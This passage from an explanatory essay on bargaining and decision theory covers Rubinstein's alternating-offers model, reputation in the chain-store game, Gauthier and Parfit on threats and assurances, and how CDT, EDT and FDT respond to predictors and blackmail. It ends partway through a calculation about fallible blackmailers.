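In real bargaining, someone who dislikes an offer can usually make another. Osborne's lecture slides *ECO2030* (2018) add one round at a time to show how much this changes the outcome. With a single offer, the proposer keeps everything. If there are two rounds and neither player loses anything by waiting, the other player gets everything, because she can refuse his offer and make the last one herself.

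Now suppose that a dollar in the next round is worth only d dollars now, where d, the discount factor, is 0.9 for both players. With two rounds, the first proposer has to offer 90% and keeps 10%. With three rounds, he also makes the last offer and gets 91%. With four, he gets 18%. The advantage of making the last offer shrinks as the deadline moves further away, and with 50 rounds the first proposer gets about 52%.

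Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, removed the deadline altogether, so that the players alternate offers until one of them accepts. Let x be the share that goes to whoever is making the offer. If she refuses his offer, it becomes her turn, and she faces exactly the situation that he faced at the start. She can then get x, which is worth dx to her now. She therefore accepts any offer of at least dx and refuses anything less. He has no reason to offer more than dx, so he keeps 1 − dx, and this has to equal x:

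x = 1 − dx

x = 1/(1 + d)

With d = 0.9, he gets 1/1.9 of the money, about 53%, and she gets about 47%. He doesn't want her to refuse, because he would then get 47% a round later, which is worth 43% now, so they agree on the first offer.

This derivation assumes that the proposer always gets the same share. Battigalli (2023), in *Bargaining with Alternating Offers*, finds the solution informally and then checks that it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. To show that it is the only one, let M be the most and m the least that a proposer gets in any such equilibrium. The responder never accepts less than dm, so M is at most 1 − dm. She always accepts more than dM, so m is at least 1 − dM. Both conditions hold only if M and m both equal 1/(1 + d).

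The responder in this model reasons as she does in the ultimatum game, but she can turn down 40% because refusing is worth 47% to her instead of nothing. As d falls toward zero, delay destroys nearly all the money and the first proposer's share rises toward 100%, with the ultimatum game as the extreme case where d is zero.

The protection is weaker for the more impatient party. If the first proposer's discount factor is d₁ and the responder's is d₂, the first proposer gets a share of (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). With d₁ = 0.9 and d₂ = 0.8, that share is 71%. If the two factors are swapped, it is 36%.

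Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount in each round of delay instead of a proportion. In that case, one side can end up with nothing. Suppose that they are dividing $10 and that each round of delay costs him 10 cents and her 20 cents. When her turn came, he would hold out for $9.90, because he could get the whole $10 a round later. That would leave her 10 cents, which is less than the wait costs her, so she does no better by refusing even if he offers her nothing. Rubinstein proved that if the first proposer has the lower cost, the only equilibrium gives him everything. Neither side has bound itself and she can make counteroffers, yet a CDT agent in her position gets nothing because waiting costs her slightly more than it costs him.

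A more basic objection is that the model's answer comes from the rule that players take turns. Tyson (2004), in *Iterative Dominance and Sequential Bargaining*, argues that this rule gives whoever has the turn a temporary monopoly on proposals, which rarely exists in real negotiations. To enforce the monopoly, a mediator would have to reject a better offer because it came out of turn. If both players can make offers at the same time in every round, there are again a great many subgame-perfect equilibria.

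Other changes have a similar effect. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the players play a separate game while they disagree, and their payoffs during that time depend on it. If they are patient enough, there can be several equilibria, some with long delays, even though both players are fully rational and well informed. Vanderschraaf mentions Avner Shaked's example, in which a version with three bargainers can end at any efficient division.

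Rasmusen shows that an even split doesn't require the players to take turns. In his model, both sides choose how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but makes the talks more likely to collapse. In his first example, toughness levels of x₁ and x₂ give the first player x₁/(x₁ + x₂) of the money, and the talks fail with probability (x₁ + x₂)/12. Both players choose a toughness of 3, so the talks fail half the time and otherwise end in an equal split. The split is equal because a player with a larger share would have more to lose from a collapse and so less reason to push harder. Under other assumptions about the risk, the chance of failure can be arbitrarily small. In the demand game, asking for one cent too much loses everything, which allows many equilibria. Rasmusen's model avoids this by assuming that a little more toughness adds only a little more risk.

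### Refusing for the sake of the next bargain

A refusal can also help later, by discouraging others from making the same demand. The economist Reinhard Selten examined this idea in 1978 using a game about a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If he stays out, he gets 1 and the store gets 5. If he enters, the store can either share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. Every rival knows what happened in the earlier towns.

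A store that cares only about profit will share the market in all 20 towns and earn 40, instead of the 100 it would earn if every rival stayed out. In the last town there is no later rival to scare off, so the store will share and the rival enters. Since he will enter whatever happens earlier, fighting in the 19th town would achieve nothing, and the rival there enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. This is the result even though it seems obvious that the store should fight the first few rivals, since each price war costs it 2 and each rival it scares off is worth 3.

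Selten accepted the logic but did not find it convincing, and said that he would try deterrence if he had to run the store. Besides CDT, the conclusion requires every rival to remain certain that the store will share, however often it has fought. A CDT rival enters only if he thinks the chance of a price war is below one half. After three price wars in a row, he may reasonably doubt that he has understood what the store wants.

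David Kreps and Robert Wilson built this doubt into the game in 1982. They assumed a small probability r that the store is stubborn and fights every rival, even at a loss. An ordinary store can then gain by behaving like a stubborn one.

In the last town, an ordinary store still shares, so the rival stays out only if he thinks the store is more likely than not to be stubborn. One town earlier, sharing would reveal that the store is ordinary, but a price war would not change the last rival's estimate if ordinary stores always fought. In equilibrium, an ordinary store fights just often enough that a price war raises the last rival's probability that the store is stubborn from r to one half. The total chance of a price war must then be 2r, so the 19th rival stays out if r is above one quarter. The required probability halves again with each earlier town.

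If r is only 1%, no rival enters while seven or more towns remain, because 1/2⁷ is less than 1%. The first 14 rivals therefore stay out, and the store doesn't have to fight any of them.

A responder who faced 20 proposers in turn could use the same method, refusing low offers early on so that later proposers would think she always refuses them. Either of two assumptions in the deferral argument rules this out. The first is that she plays only once, and the second is that the proposer is certain she cares only about money. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a 1% doubt about a player's motives is enough to restore most of the deterrence, provided that later opponents can see what the player did. But people who make threats can build reputations too. A man who threatens to break shop windows with a hammer might break a few at a loss and then collect $10 from every other shop in town.

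Both sides may also be trying to look stubborn. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modeled this case in 2000, and Tyson counts their model among those that do not depend on a fixed order of offers. As Rasmusen describes it, each player has a small chance of being a bull-headed type who never backs down, and an ordinary player must decide how long to hold out before giving in.

Suppose that each of them has asked for $6 of the $10, that either can end the dispute by accepting $4, and that each round of waiting shrinks the value of the money by a tenth. If she waits, there is some probability c that he gives in during the next round, and she gets $6. Otherwise she can still take the $4. Waiting is therefore worth

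0.9 × (6c + 4(1 − c))

When c is about 0.22, this equals the $4 she could take now. In equilibrium, each side gives in at roughly that rate, which leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. If both had asked for $8, the rate would be only about 0.04, and they would probably waste much more of the money before agreeing.

The longer he holds out, the more likely it is that he really is stubborn. If she at first thought this 1% likely, she would be almost sure of it after about 18 rounds, and an ordinary player in her position would have given in by then. Either of them may concede first, and CDT does not determine which. On average, holding out gets her no more than the $4 she could have taken at the start, since the chance of getting $6 only just makes up for what she loses by waiting.

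## Whether a disposition that pays makes the act rational

When the car buyer could tell which kind of seller he faced, the seller who gives in made $300 and the seller known to refuse made $1,500. Critics of CDT infer from such comparisons that giving in is irrational. The inference has three steps:

1. People known to refuse do better, by their own standards, than people known to concede.
2. If one way of making decisions serves a person's aims better than another, it is the more rational way.
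3. If a way of making decisions is rational, so are the acts it leads to, including a refusal that only costs money.

A defender of CDT can accept the first step, since CDT recommends becoming a refuser when there is time to do so and others will notice. It is harder to say whether refusing is still rational once the buyer has signed his contract and the seller can get only $300 or nothing. The philosophers David Gauthier and Derek Parfit debated this question in the 1980s and 1990s, using examples of promises and threats.

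### The farmer who is moving to Florida

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbor's a week or so later. Both do better if they harvest together. She will help him only if she expects him to help her in return. But he is indifferent to her, and he has no reputation to protect because he is selling his farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida.

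Suppose her help is worth $500 to him and helping her would cost him $200. Once she has helped him, returning the help would only lose him $200, so under CDT he stays at home. She foresees this and doesn't help him, so both harvest alone. He can't fool her, because she is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar. A sincere assurance would persuade her, but he can't give one while he believes he will have sufficient reason to break it.

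The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible and judges each act by whether it serves that aim. He does worse by that standard than a farmer whose neighbor could trust him, because he ends up $300 poorer.

One might answer that the farmer did as well as a person like him could do. Gauthier replies that being rational does not limit what someone can do in the way that a lack of talent does. The farmer is able to return the help but thinks he has better reason not to. If thinking this way costs him money, Gauthier suspects that the farmer is mistaken about what counts as a good reason.

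Gauthier therefore assesses ways of deliberating before he assesses acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting both the acts it makes possible and the acts it selects. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads him to honor assurances can give them sincerely. Returning the help is then rational because a rational way of deliberating supports it, even though staying at home would be better for him at that point.

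Gauthier's opponent holds that the farmer should instead make himself believe, falsely, that he will have good reason to return the help. Gauthier finds no inconsistency in this position but thinks it relies on a poor analogy between acts and beliefs. A belief can be useful and false because truth is a standard separate from usefulness. The opponent assumes that acts are also judged by a separate standard, namely their effects from the time of action onward. Gauthier sees no reason to accept that standard when following it defeats the aim it is supposed to serve.

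### Which commitments to keep

Gauthier thinks a rational person may break an assurance if keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never given it. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better to promise nothing, so he may break the promise. But someone who offers $100 for an object that he could have had for $50 should still pay if the object is worth $100 to him, because he is no worse off than if he had made no offer. Nobody would deal with a buyer who felt free to abandon any offer he later thought too generous.

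When the time comes to act, the agent compares how well his life will go if he keeps the commitment with how well it would have gone if he had never made it. He keeps it if keeping it is at least as good, and otherwise does whatever is best from then on. The Florida farmer returns the help because that leaves him $300 better off than harvesting alone.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the agent should drink by the same test, because a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. Gauthier observes that it would be worth spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into one's mouth in the morning, if this were the only way to earn the million. Deciding to drink, and then drinking, earns the same money with less discomfort.

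Threats do much worse on this test. In another of Gauthier's examples, two farmers share a lane to the public road and have always maintained it together. One decides to stop because she expects the other, who needs the lane, to maintain it alone. He threatens to let it fall into ruin, but she stops anyway. Without the threat, he would now be maintaining the lane alone, which he prefers to having no lane. Carrying out the threat therefore leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so he should not carry it out. If he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat.

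In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier withdraws his earlier argument that a threat it was rational to make is also rational to carry out. Lewis had disputed that argument. When a threat fails, its maker learns that it did her no good, and she would be ignoring this knowledge if she carried out the threat.

The change also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose that harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer and 9 to his neighbor. If they help each other, she gets 10, while he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. His expected payoff is 6.4, so an assurance looks worthwhile. But if he turns out to be unlucky, honoring it leaves him with 0 instead of 5, and under Gauthier's test he should break it. His neighbor can work out that he will help her only when he is lucky, which makes helping him worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her. That is less than 9, so she declines. Both would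 expect to gain from a firm assurance, but he can't give one.

To avoid some of these losses, Gauthier extends the test from single commitments to policies. A firm that retaliates against every price cut may lose by retaliating today, but it should still retaliate if it is better off than if it had never had the policy. On this test, if the man with the hammer has threatened only one shop and its owner refuses, he should keep the hammer, because throwing it would leave him $5 worse off than if he had stayed at home. If he has already collected $10 from each of 19 shops under a policy of carrying out his threats, he should throw it at the twentieth, because he would still be $185 ahead.

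Gauthier adds that no rational policy can include an apocalyptic threat, which is one that would harm the threatener more, if carried out, than the whole policy could benefit them. This is true no matter how unlikely the threat is to fail. He also suggests that threats might have no place among fully rational people, who may respond with a policy of resistance.

Gauthier's theory gives CDT's critics only limited support, because it can agree with CDT when a threat fails. Suppose a responder in a single ultimatum game announces that she will refuse anything under $5, and the proposer offers $1 anyway. If she refuses, she gets nothing, whereas she would have had the dollar if she had made no announcement. She should therefore accept the dollar under Gauthier's test, as she should under CDT.

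The two theories can disagree in a longer series. Suppose the shop owner's known policy of ignoring threats has already deterred 12 men, each of whom would have collected $10. A thirteenth man has bound himself to throw his hammer if she doesn't pay, and she expects no more threats after this one. Refusing costs her $100, which is less than the $130 she would have paid all 13 men without the policy, so by Gauthier's test she should refuse. Under CDT she should pay the $10, because her choice now can't affect what the policy has already saved her.

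### The bomb and the coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit puts someone in the shop owner's position with her life at risk. He is responding to earlier versions of Gauthier's theory, which assessed dispositions instead of policies, and he considers several principles that might connect a good disposition to a rational act.

In the case he calls Your Fatal Threat, two people are alone on a desert island, and each can see what the other intends. The man becomes a "threat-fulfiller". He plans to make the woman his slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. Her only way to stay free is to become a "threat-ignorer", and she does. This should have protected her, but in a momentary lapse he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If she ignores him, they will both die.

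According to principle (A), it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed it would make one's life go better. She acquired hers for this reason, so (A) implies that she should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later adopted a weaker principle.

Under principle (B), it is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Once the man has made his threat, she no longer has reason to believe this, so (B) allows her to hand over the coconut. Parfit then supposes instead that she would have died some time ago without the disposition, perhaps by obeying an order that proved fatal. In that case acquiring it made her life go better, even if she dies today, so under (B) it is rational for her to keep the coconut.

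If her only alternative were slavery, dying might not be much of a loss. Parfit therefore adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and she will soon be free if she gives up the coconut. He argues that even Gauthier must now advise her to get rid of her disposition if she can. If it would be irrational to keep the disposition, Parfit sees no reason to think that acting on it and dying must be rational.

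Principle (C) says that it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but it undermines Gauthier's case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, they may do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break their word in secret. By the time the Florida farmer has to help his neighbor, he has already gained everything he will ever gain from being trustworthy, so (C) does not support helping her.

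Gauthier could answer that a trustworthy person is unable to drop the disposition when it suits him. Parfit replies that this kind of inability does not make an act rational. If the woman on the island could not bring herself to hand over the coconut, we might excuse her, but we would not have to call her choice rational.

### The robber and the drug

Parfit's other case, Schelling's Case, is a problem for all three principles. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid getting caught. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. Threats no longer work on him, and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber will probably leave without killing anyone.

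It was rational for the man to take the drug, and being drugged benefits him while the robber is there. But his acts in that state are still irrational. He beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

Gauthier replies that these acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The beatings and the fire now have only bad effects, but they still result from a disposition that the man had good reason to acquire and benefits from having, so (A), (B) and (C) all count them as rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

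In his dispute with Lewis over deterrence, Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy needs only the intention or disposition to succeed, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects, which a person can expect and still think irrational.

Parfit also considers the claim that people would do better if they believed Gauthier's theory. This would make the belief useful without making it true. He imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that only someone called Bertie who wears a pink bow tie can act rationally. Gauthier accepts that a demon could make it worthwhile to hold false beliefs about rationality.

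Schelling's Case does not refute Gauthier's theory in *Assure and Threaten*. Under that theory, an earlier act restricts later choices only if the agent could not have performed it while intending to choose differently later. The man could have taken the drug while intending to leave his manuscripts alone, so burning them fails Gauthier's test.

The coconut case is more of a problem for Gauthier's test, which is whether the woman is better off than if she had never had her policy. If the policy once saved her life, she is. Gauthier allows people to change their minds when circumstances differ from what they expected, which might cover the rescuers' arrival, but we can suppose that she had always known a ship would come. Under the test, she should then die over a coconut because her policy saved her life some time ago. In the same way, the shop owner should lose an extra $90 because of 12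 men who are never coming back.

Parfit's conclusion agrees with CDT and with Lewis's reply about deterrence. His cases show that the third step of the critics' inference does not hold in general. Critics can still argue that a theory is flawed if its followers predictably end up poorer.

### Whether losing money counts against a theory

Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a question that one-boxers, who take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, might ask CDT agents. Most one-boxers leave with a million dollars, while most CDT agents leave with a thousand. A common reply is that irrational people do well here because the predictor rewards irrationality.

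Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, rejects this reply. The predictor rewards people whom he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. A demon who killed everyone who followed CDT would be punishing them for their theory, so their deaths would not count against it. Greene compares this to a trial of a flu treatment in which someone poisons all the patients who receive it. Newcomb's problem is a fair test by this standard, so Greene thinks defenders of CDT should admit that rational people do worse in it.

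Greene treats such cases as experiments and asks what the experimenter should vary. If she varies the act and keeps the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If she varies the theory people follow and lets the predictor respond to each theory, people whose theory recommends taking one box do far better. Greene calls theories designed to do well in the second experiment "success-first" theories. He favors that experiment because it seems odd to him that being rational should prevent people from reaching their goals.

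The car sale gives the same two results. Giving in does better once the buyer has signed his contract, and being a refuser does better if he first finds out what kind of seller he faces. But the second result depends on how many buyers can recognize a refuser. Suppose a fraction f can and will pay her $6,500, while the rest sign the contract whoever the seller is. Refusing then earns $1,500f on average, and giving in always earns $300, so refusing is better only when f is above 0.2. A critic who relies on this kind of test therefore has to show that enough buyers can tell sellers apart. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

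Greene notes that the version of Gauthier's theory in *Assure and Threaten* succeeds in problems about assurances but fails in problems about threats.

EDT does well in Newcomb's problem but loses money elsewhere. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses an example by Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose. She can expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

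### The excuse that the agent could not bind herself

A defender can also blame such losses on the agent's situation. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) did this with a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its fraction of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will lose her place in Eden, which she values at 10.

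Eve's decision about any one piece has no effect on the others and cannot by itself make the total infinite, so taking that piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the rest. Under both CDT and EDT, she should therefore take every piece, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that the case shows the value of being able to bind oneself and does not count against the standard theories.

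Meacham generalizes their defense into the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. This would excuse many of the concessions that CDT recommends. The car seller, for example, gives in to the buyer's contract because she had no chance to sign one of her own first.

The Binding Principle does not explain away all of CDT's losses. Meacham points out that an agent cannot bind herself in time if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made his prediction before she was born. Likewise, a car seller cannot bind herself in time if the buyer signed his contract because of a report on her that he read before she had heard of him. EDT, however, does well in the baseball example if the agent can bind herself before hearing the first prediction. The Binding Principle therefore helps EDT more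 than CDT in the argument about which theory's followers end up richer.

Meacham rejects the principle in any case. Giving an agent the ability to bind herself adds to her options and so changes the decision problem. A defender of CDT who says that the seller would have been fine with a contract of her own is describing a different situation. Some philosophers have defended CDT in a similar way in the case of the man whom Death will meet in Damascus or Aleppo, by supposing that he has a coin whose fall Death can't predict. Such a coin would help him, but he doesn't have one in the original case.

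Meacham does accept a narrower excuse. If no theory could avoid a loss without binding, the loss is no objection to any particular theory. But he thinks that some theories can avoid the losses in these cases, and he describes one, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the start. She evaluates a complete plan S, which covers every decision she might face, by

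CoEU(S) = Σ_w ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here w is a way things could turn out, ic(w : S) is the probability she would initially have given to w if she followed S, and iu(w) is how good w initially seemed to her. The formula can be causal or evidential, depending on how one reads the colon. She then does whatever the best plan prescribes for her present situation. Eve may stop at some point even though nothing binds her.

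Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has drawbacks of its own. Under the theory, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar should go there and not drink, even if she expects to drink once she arrives. Under the evidential version, an agent in Newcomb's problem should leave the extra $1,000 behind even when she can see what is in both boxes.

Greene finds a further difficulty in the causal version. Before she has any evidence, the agent has to estimate how likely it is that the predictor has not yet made his prediction. If the predictor is nearly perfect, she should plan to take one box only when this probability is above 0.001. It is hard to see how someone without evidence could estimate it.

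### A loss without a threat

A CDT agent who concedes or takes both boxes can defend her choice as the best one available in her position. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a case where this defense is unavailable, because the agent could walk away without losing anything but pays to take part.

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them think that her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and he has no way of choosing at random. Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the money, so on average he gets

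0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT buyer declines. A CDT buyer reasons from his probabilities for what the seller predicted yesterday. Let p₁ be his probability that she expected him to buy the first box, p₂ the second, and p₀ neither. The first box contains money if she predicted the second box or neither, and the second contains money if she predicted the first box or neither:

P(money in first box) = p₀ + p₂

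P(money in second box) = p₀ + p₁

Because p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. By CDT's formula, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents on average.

He can foresee all this and still buy. As he leans toward one box, he becomes more confident that the money is in the other, just as the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo becomes more confident that Death is in whichever city he leans toward. If he deliberates until his probabilities settle at one half for each box, he still expects to gain 50 cents by buying either one. The deliberation that Joyce and Skyrms describe therefore doesn't stop him from buying.

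The seller doesn't have to be a very good predictor. If she is right 60% of the time and puts in $2.25 instead of $3, then under CDT the better box looks worth at least 12.5 cents more than its price, but the buyer loses 10 cents on average. Any accuracy above one half is enough if she chooses the right amount to put in.

CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate an average loss, so a defender might object to an argument that relies on one. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer with a version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he treats that future purchase as he would treat anyone else's, so he expects to lose 25 cents and pays the 20 cents to avoid it. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers,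 but he can't commit himself on Monday to refusing on Tuesday.

Defenders can deny that anyone could predict a CDT agent in this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that most people are somewhat predictable even when it hurts them. One online rock-paper-scissors program had won 61% more rounds against people than it had lost, out of about 2.2 million. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

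Tossing a coin would help the buyer only if the seller allowed it. She could empty both boxes whenever she saw him toss a coin. The toss would then cause a loss, so a CDT buyer would choose without tossing and be as predictable as before.

The Binding Principle doesn't excuse the single sale either. Suppose the buyer can bind himself on the day of the sale. Yesterday's prediction is already fixed, so under CDT he should bind himself to buying a box. He would bind himself to walking away only if he could do so before the prediction.

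Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changing CDT. A buyer could take several sets of probabilities seriously and judge each option by the least favorable of them. Each box then looks likely to be empty, so he buys neither. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so adds $1,000 under every set. This change keeps much of CDT but drops the rule that an agent maximizes expected value under one set of probabilities.

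They call the case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. Buying a box is certainly harder to excuse than making a concession, because the buyer knew of a free alternative. But the case gives little support to refusing threats or low offers, since turning down the boxes costs nothing, while turning down $1 in the ultimatum game costs a dollar. An EDT agent buys neither box but still takes the dollar.

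## Functional and updateless theories that refuse threats

The seller of the two closed boxes made money from CDT agents by predicting their choices, and a blackmailer who threatens only people who will pay works in much the same way. Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to stop both from profiting without requiring the agent to commit herself in advance. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) changes what the agent supposes when she considers an act. A CDT agent supposes that she acts differently and works out the effects, whereas an FDT agent supposes that her way of deciding gives a different answer wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

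### How FDT evaluates an act

Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine the sum coming out differently on one while the other still showed 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same arithmetic. If the calculators are both pink, that is a coincidence, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

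They treat a decision as the result of a calculation too. An accurate predictor has in effect worked out the agent's answer in advance, so her act and the prediction depend on the same calculation. Slightly simplified, the two theories recommend:

CDT: the act a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome under the conditions after the bar, and x is what the agent has observed. The term do(…) means setting one variable to a chosen value, adjusting everything that depends on it, and leaving the rest unchanged. A CDT agent sets her physical act, so only its effects change. An FDT agent sets her decision procedure's output for x, which changes both her act and any accurate prediction of it.

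In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent therefore supposes that if her decision procedure outputs "one box", the predictor has probably foreseen this and filled the opaque box. She takes only that box. An EDT agent would do the same, but he also considers correlations between the act and the world that don't depend on the decision procedure, which an FDT agent ignores.

The difference matters in an unusual kind of extortion. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true, and writes to ask her for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house is sound. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. A homeowner who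 pays gets the letter when her house is sound, and one who refuses gets it when her house is infested, so the one who pays loses $1,000 when her house is sound and gains nothing by it. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

### Mechanical blackmail

CDT and FDT disagree about a more ordinary threat. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, she cannot stop and that will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Starting the program also sends the victim a letter.

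| What happens | Victim | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| She never starts the program | $0 | $0 |
| She starts it and the victim pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| She starts it and the victim refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

This threat is credible because the program will carry it out whatever the blackmailer wants by then. She gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 otherwise, so she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts payment.

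Under CDT, a victim who has received the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. An EDT victim also knows that the program is running, so she makes the same comparison and pays too. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails both.

An FDT victim compares what happens under each possible output of her decision procedure. If it outputs "pay" in response to a letter like this one, the blackmailer has foreseen this and started the program, and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer has foreseen this and not started the program, and she loses nothing. Refusing is better, so FDT recommends it even after she has received the letter. The blackmailer predicts that she will refuse and therefore never sends the letter.

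The victim supposes that nobody sent the letter she is holding, which sounds like refusing to face facts. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents also imagine something impossible. When a CDT victim considers refusing, she imagines that a perfect predictor wrongly expected her to pay.

### Prediction and the refusal to update

The two formulas also differ in how they use the observation x. CDT's formula contains Obs = x, so the agent discards every possibility that conflicts with what she has seen, including the possibility that no letter came. In FDT's formula, x appears only as the input to the decision procedure. The FDT victim uses the letter to identify which decision she faces, but she judges each response across all the possibilities, including those without a letter. Theories that work this way are called updateless.

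*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) considers the two changes separately. In its example, a researcher obtains the code of a rich stock-trading program and can predict it perfectly. He can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay.

An ordinary CDT program pays once the virus is out. Soares and Fallenstein then describe a version of CDT that chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and keeps to it. This version still counts only causal effects. But it evaluates policies from a point before the researcher studies the code, when adopting a policy of refusal would cause him to leave the program alone, so the program adopts that policy.

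In a second case, which they call retro blackmail, the researcher already has the program's original code, and the program can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. A CDT program declines because it thinks it can no longer influence his prediction, which is based on the old code. It reasons that if it faces the virus anyway, being able to pay will save it $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to stop someone from making the change. Choosing policies isn't enough here, because the prediction is still causally out of reach. The program also has to recognize that the old copy of its code will reach the same answer as it does.

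| | Treats the threat as settled | Chooses a policy without updating on the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only causal effects | CDT: pays | Refuses, unless the blackmailer already had the code |
| Also counts the link with predictions | EDT: pays | FDT: refuses |

EDT's entry shows that taking account of predictions is not enough to make an agent refuse a threat. The same was true in the ultimatum game, where an EDT responder who has seen an offer of $1 accepts it, just as a CDT responder does.

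An EDT responder's choice can depend on whether she sees the offer first. Suppose the proposer predicts with 90% accuracy whether she will insist on $5 or settle for $1, and seals the matching offer in an envelope. If she writes down her minimum before opening it, she expects 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 from insisting on $5 and 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $5 = $1.40 from settling for $1, so she insists. If she opens the envelope first and finds $1, she takes it.

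A CDT responder writes $1 as her minimum even when the envelope is sealed, because a lower minimum cannot change the offer and never leaves her with less. Causal reasoning therefore costs her money in this version. But in the ordinary game, agents defer mainly because they update on the other side's move before deciding how to answer it. Replacing causal reasoning with evidential reasoning makes no difference there, while removing the update lets even a causal reasoner refuse, provided that her policy can still affect the proposer's prediction.

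This also explains why FDT's critics and defenders find it hard to settle their disagreement. In most choices, it is sensible to treat what one has seen as settled. A driver who sees that the bridge is down doesn't ask which policy would have been best if it were standing. Under FDT, she wouldn't need to either, because her way of choosing a route had no influence on the bridge.

### When predictors make mistakes

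With a perfect predictor, the FDT victim never has to refuse anything, because the letter never comes. A fallible blackmailer sometimes writes to someone who will refuse. Suppose that she always threatens people who would pay, and threatens people who would refuse with probability r. The average costs of the two policies are

cost of paying = $1,000

cost of refusing = r × $1,000,000

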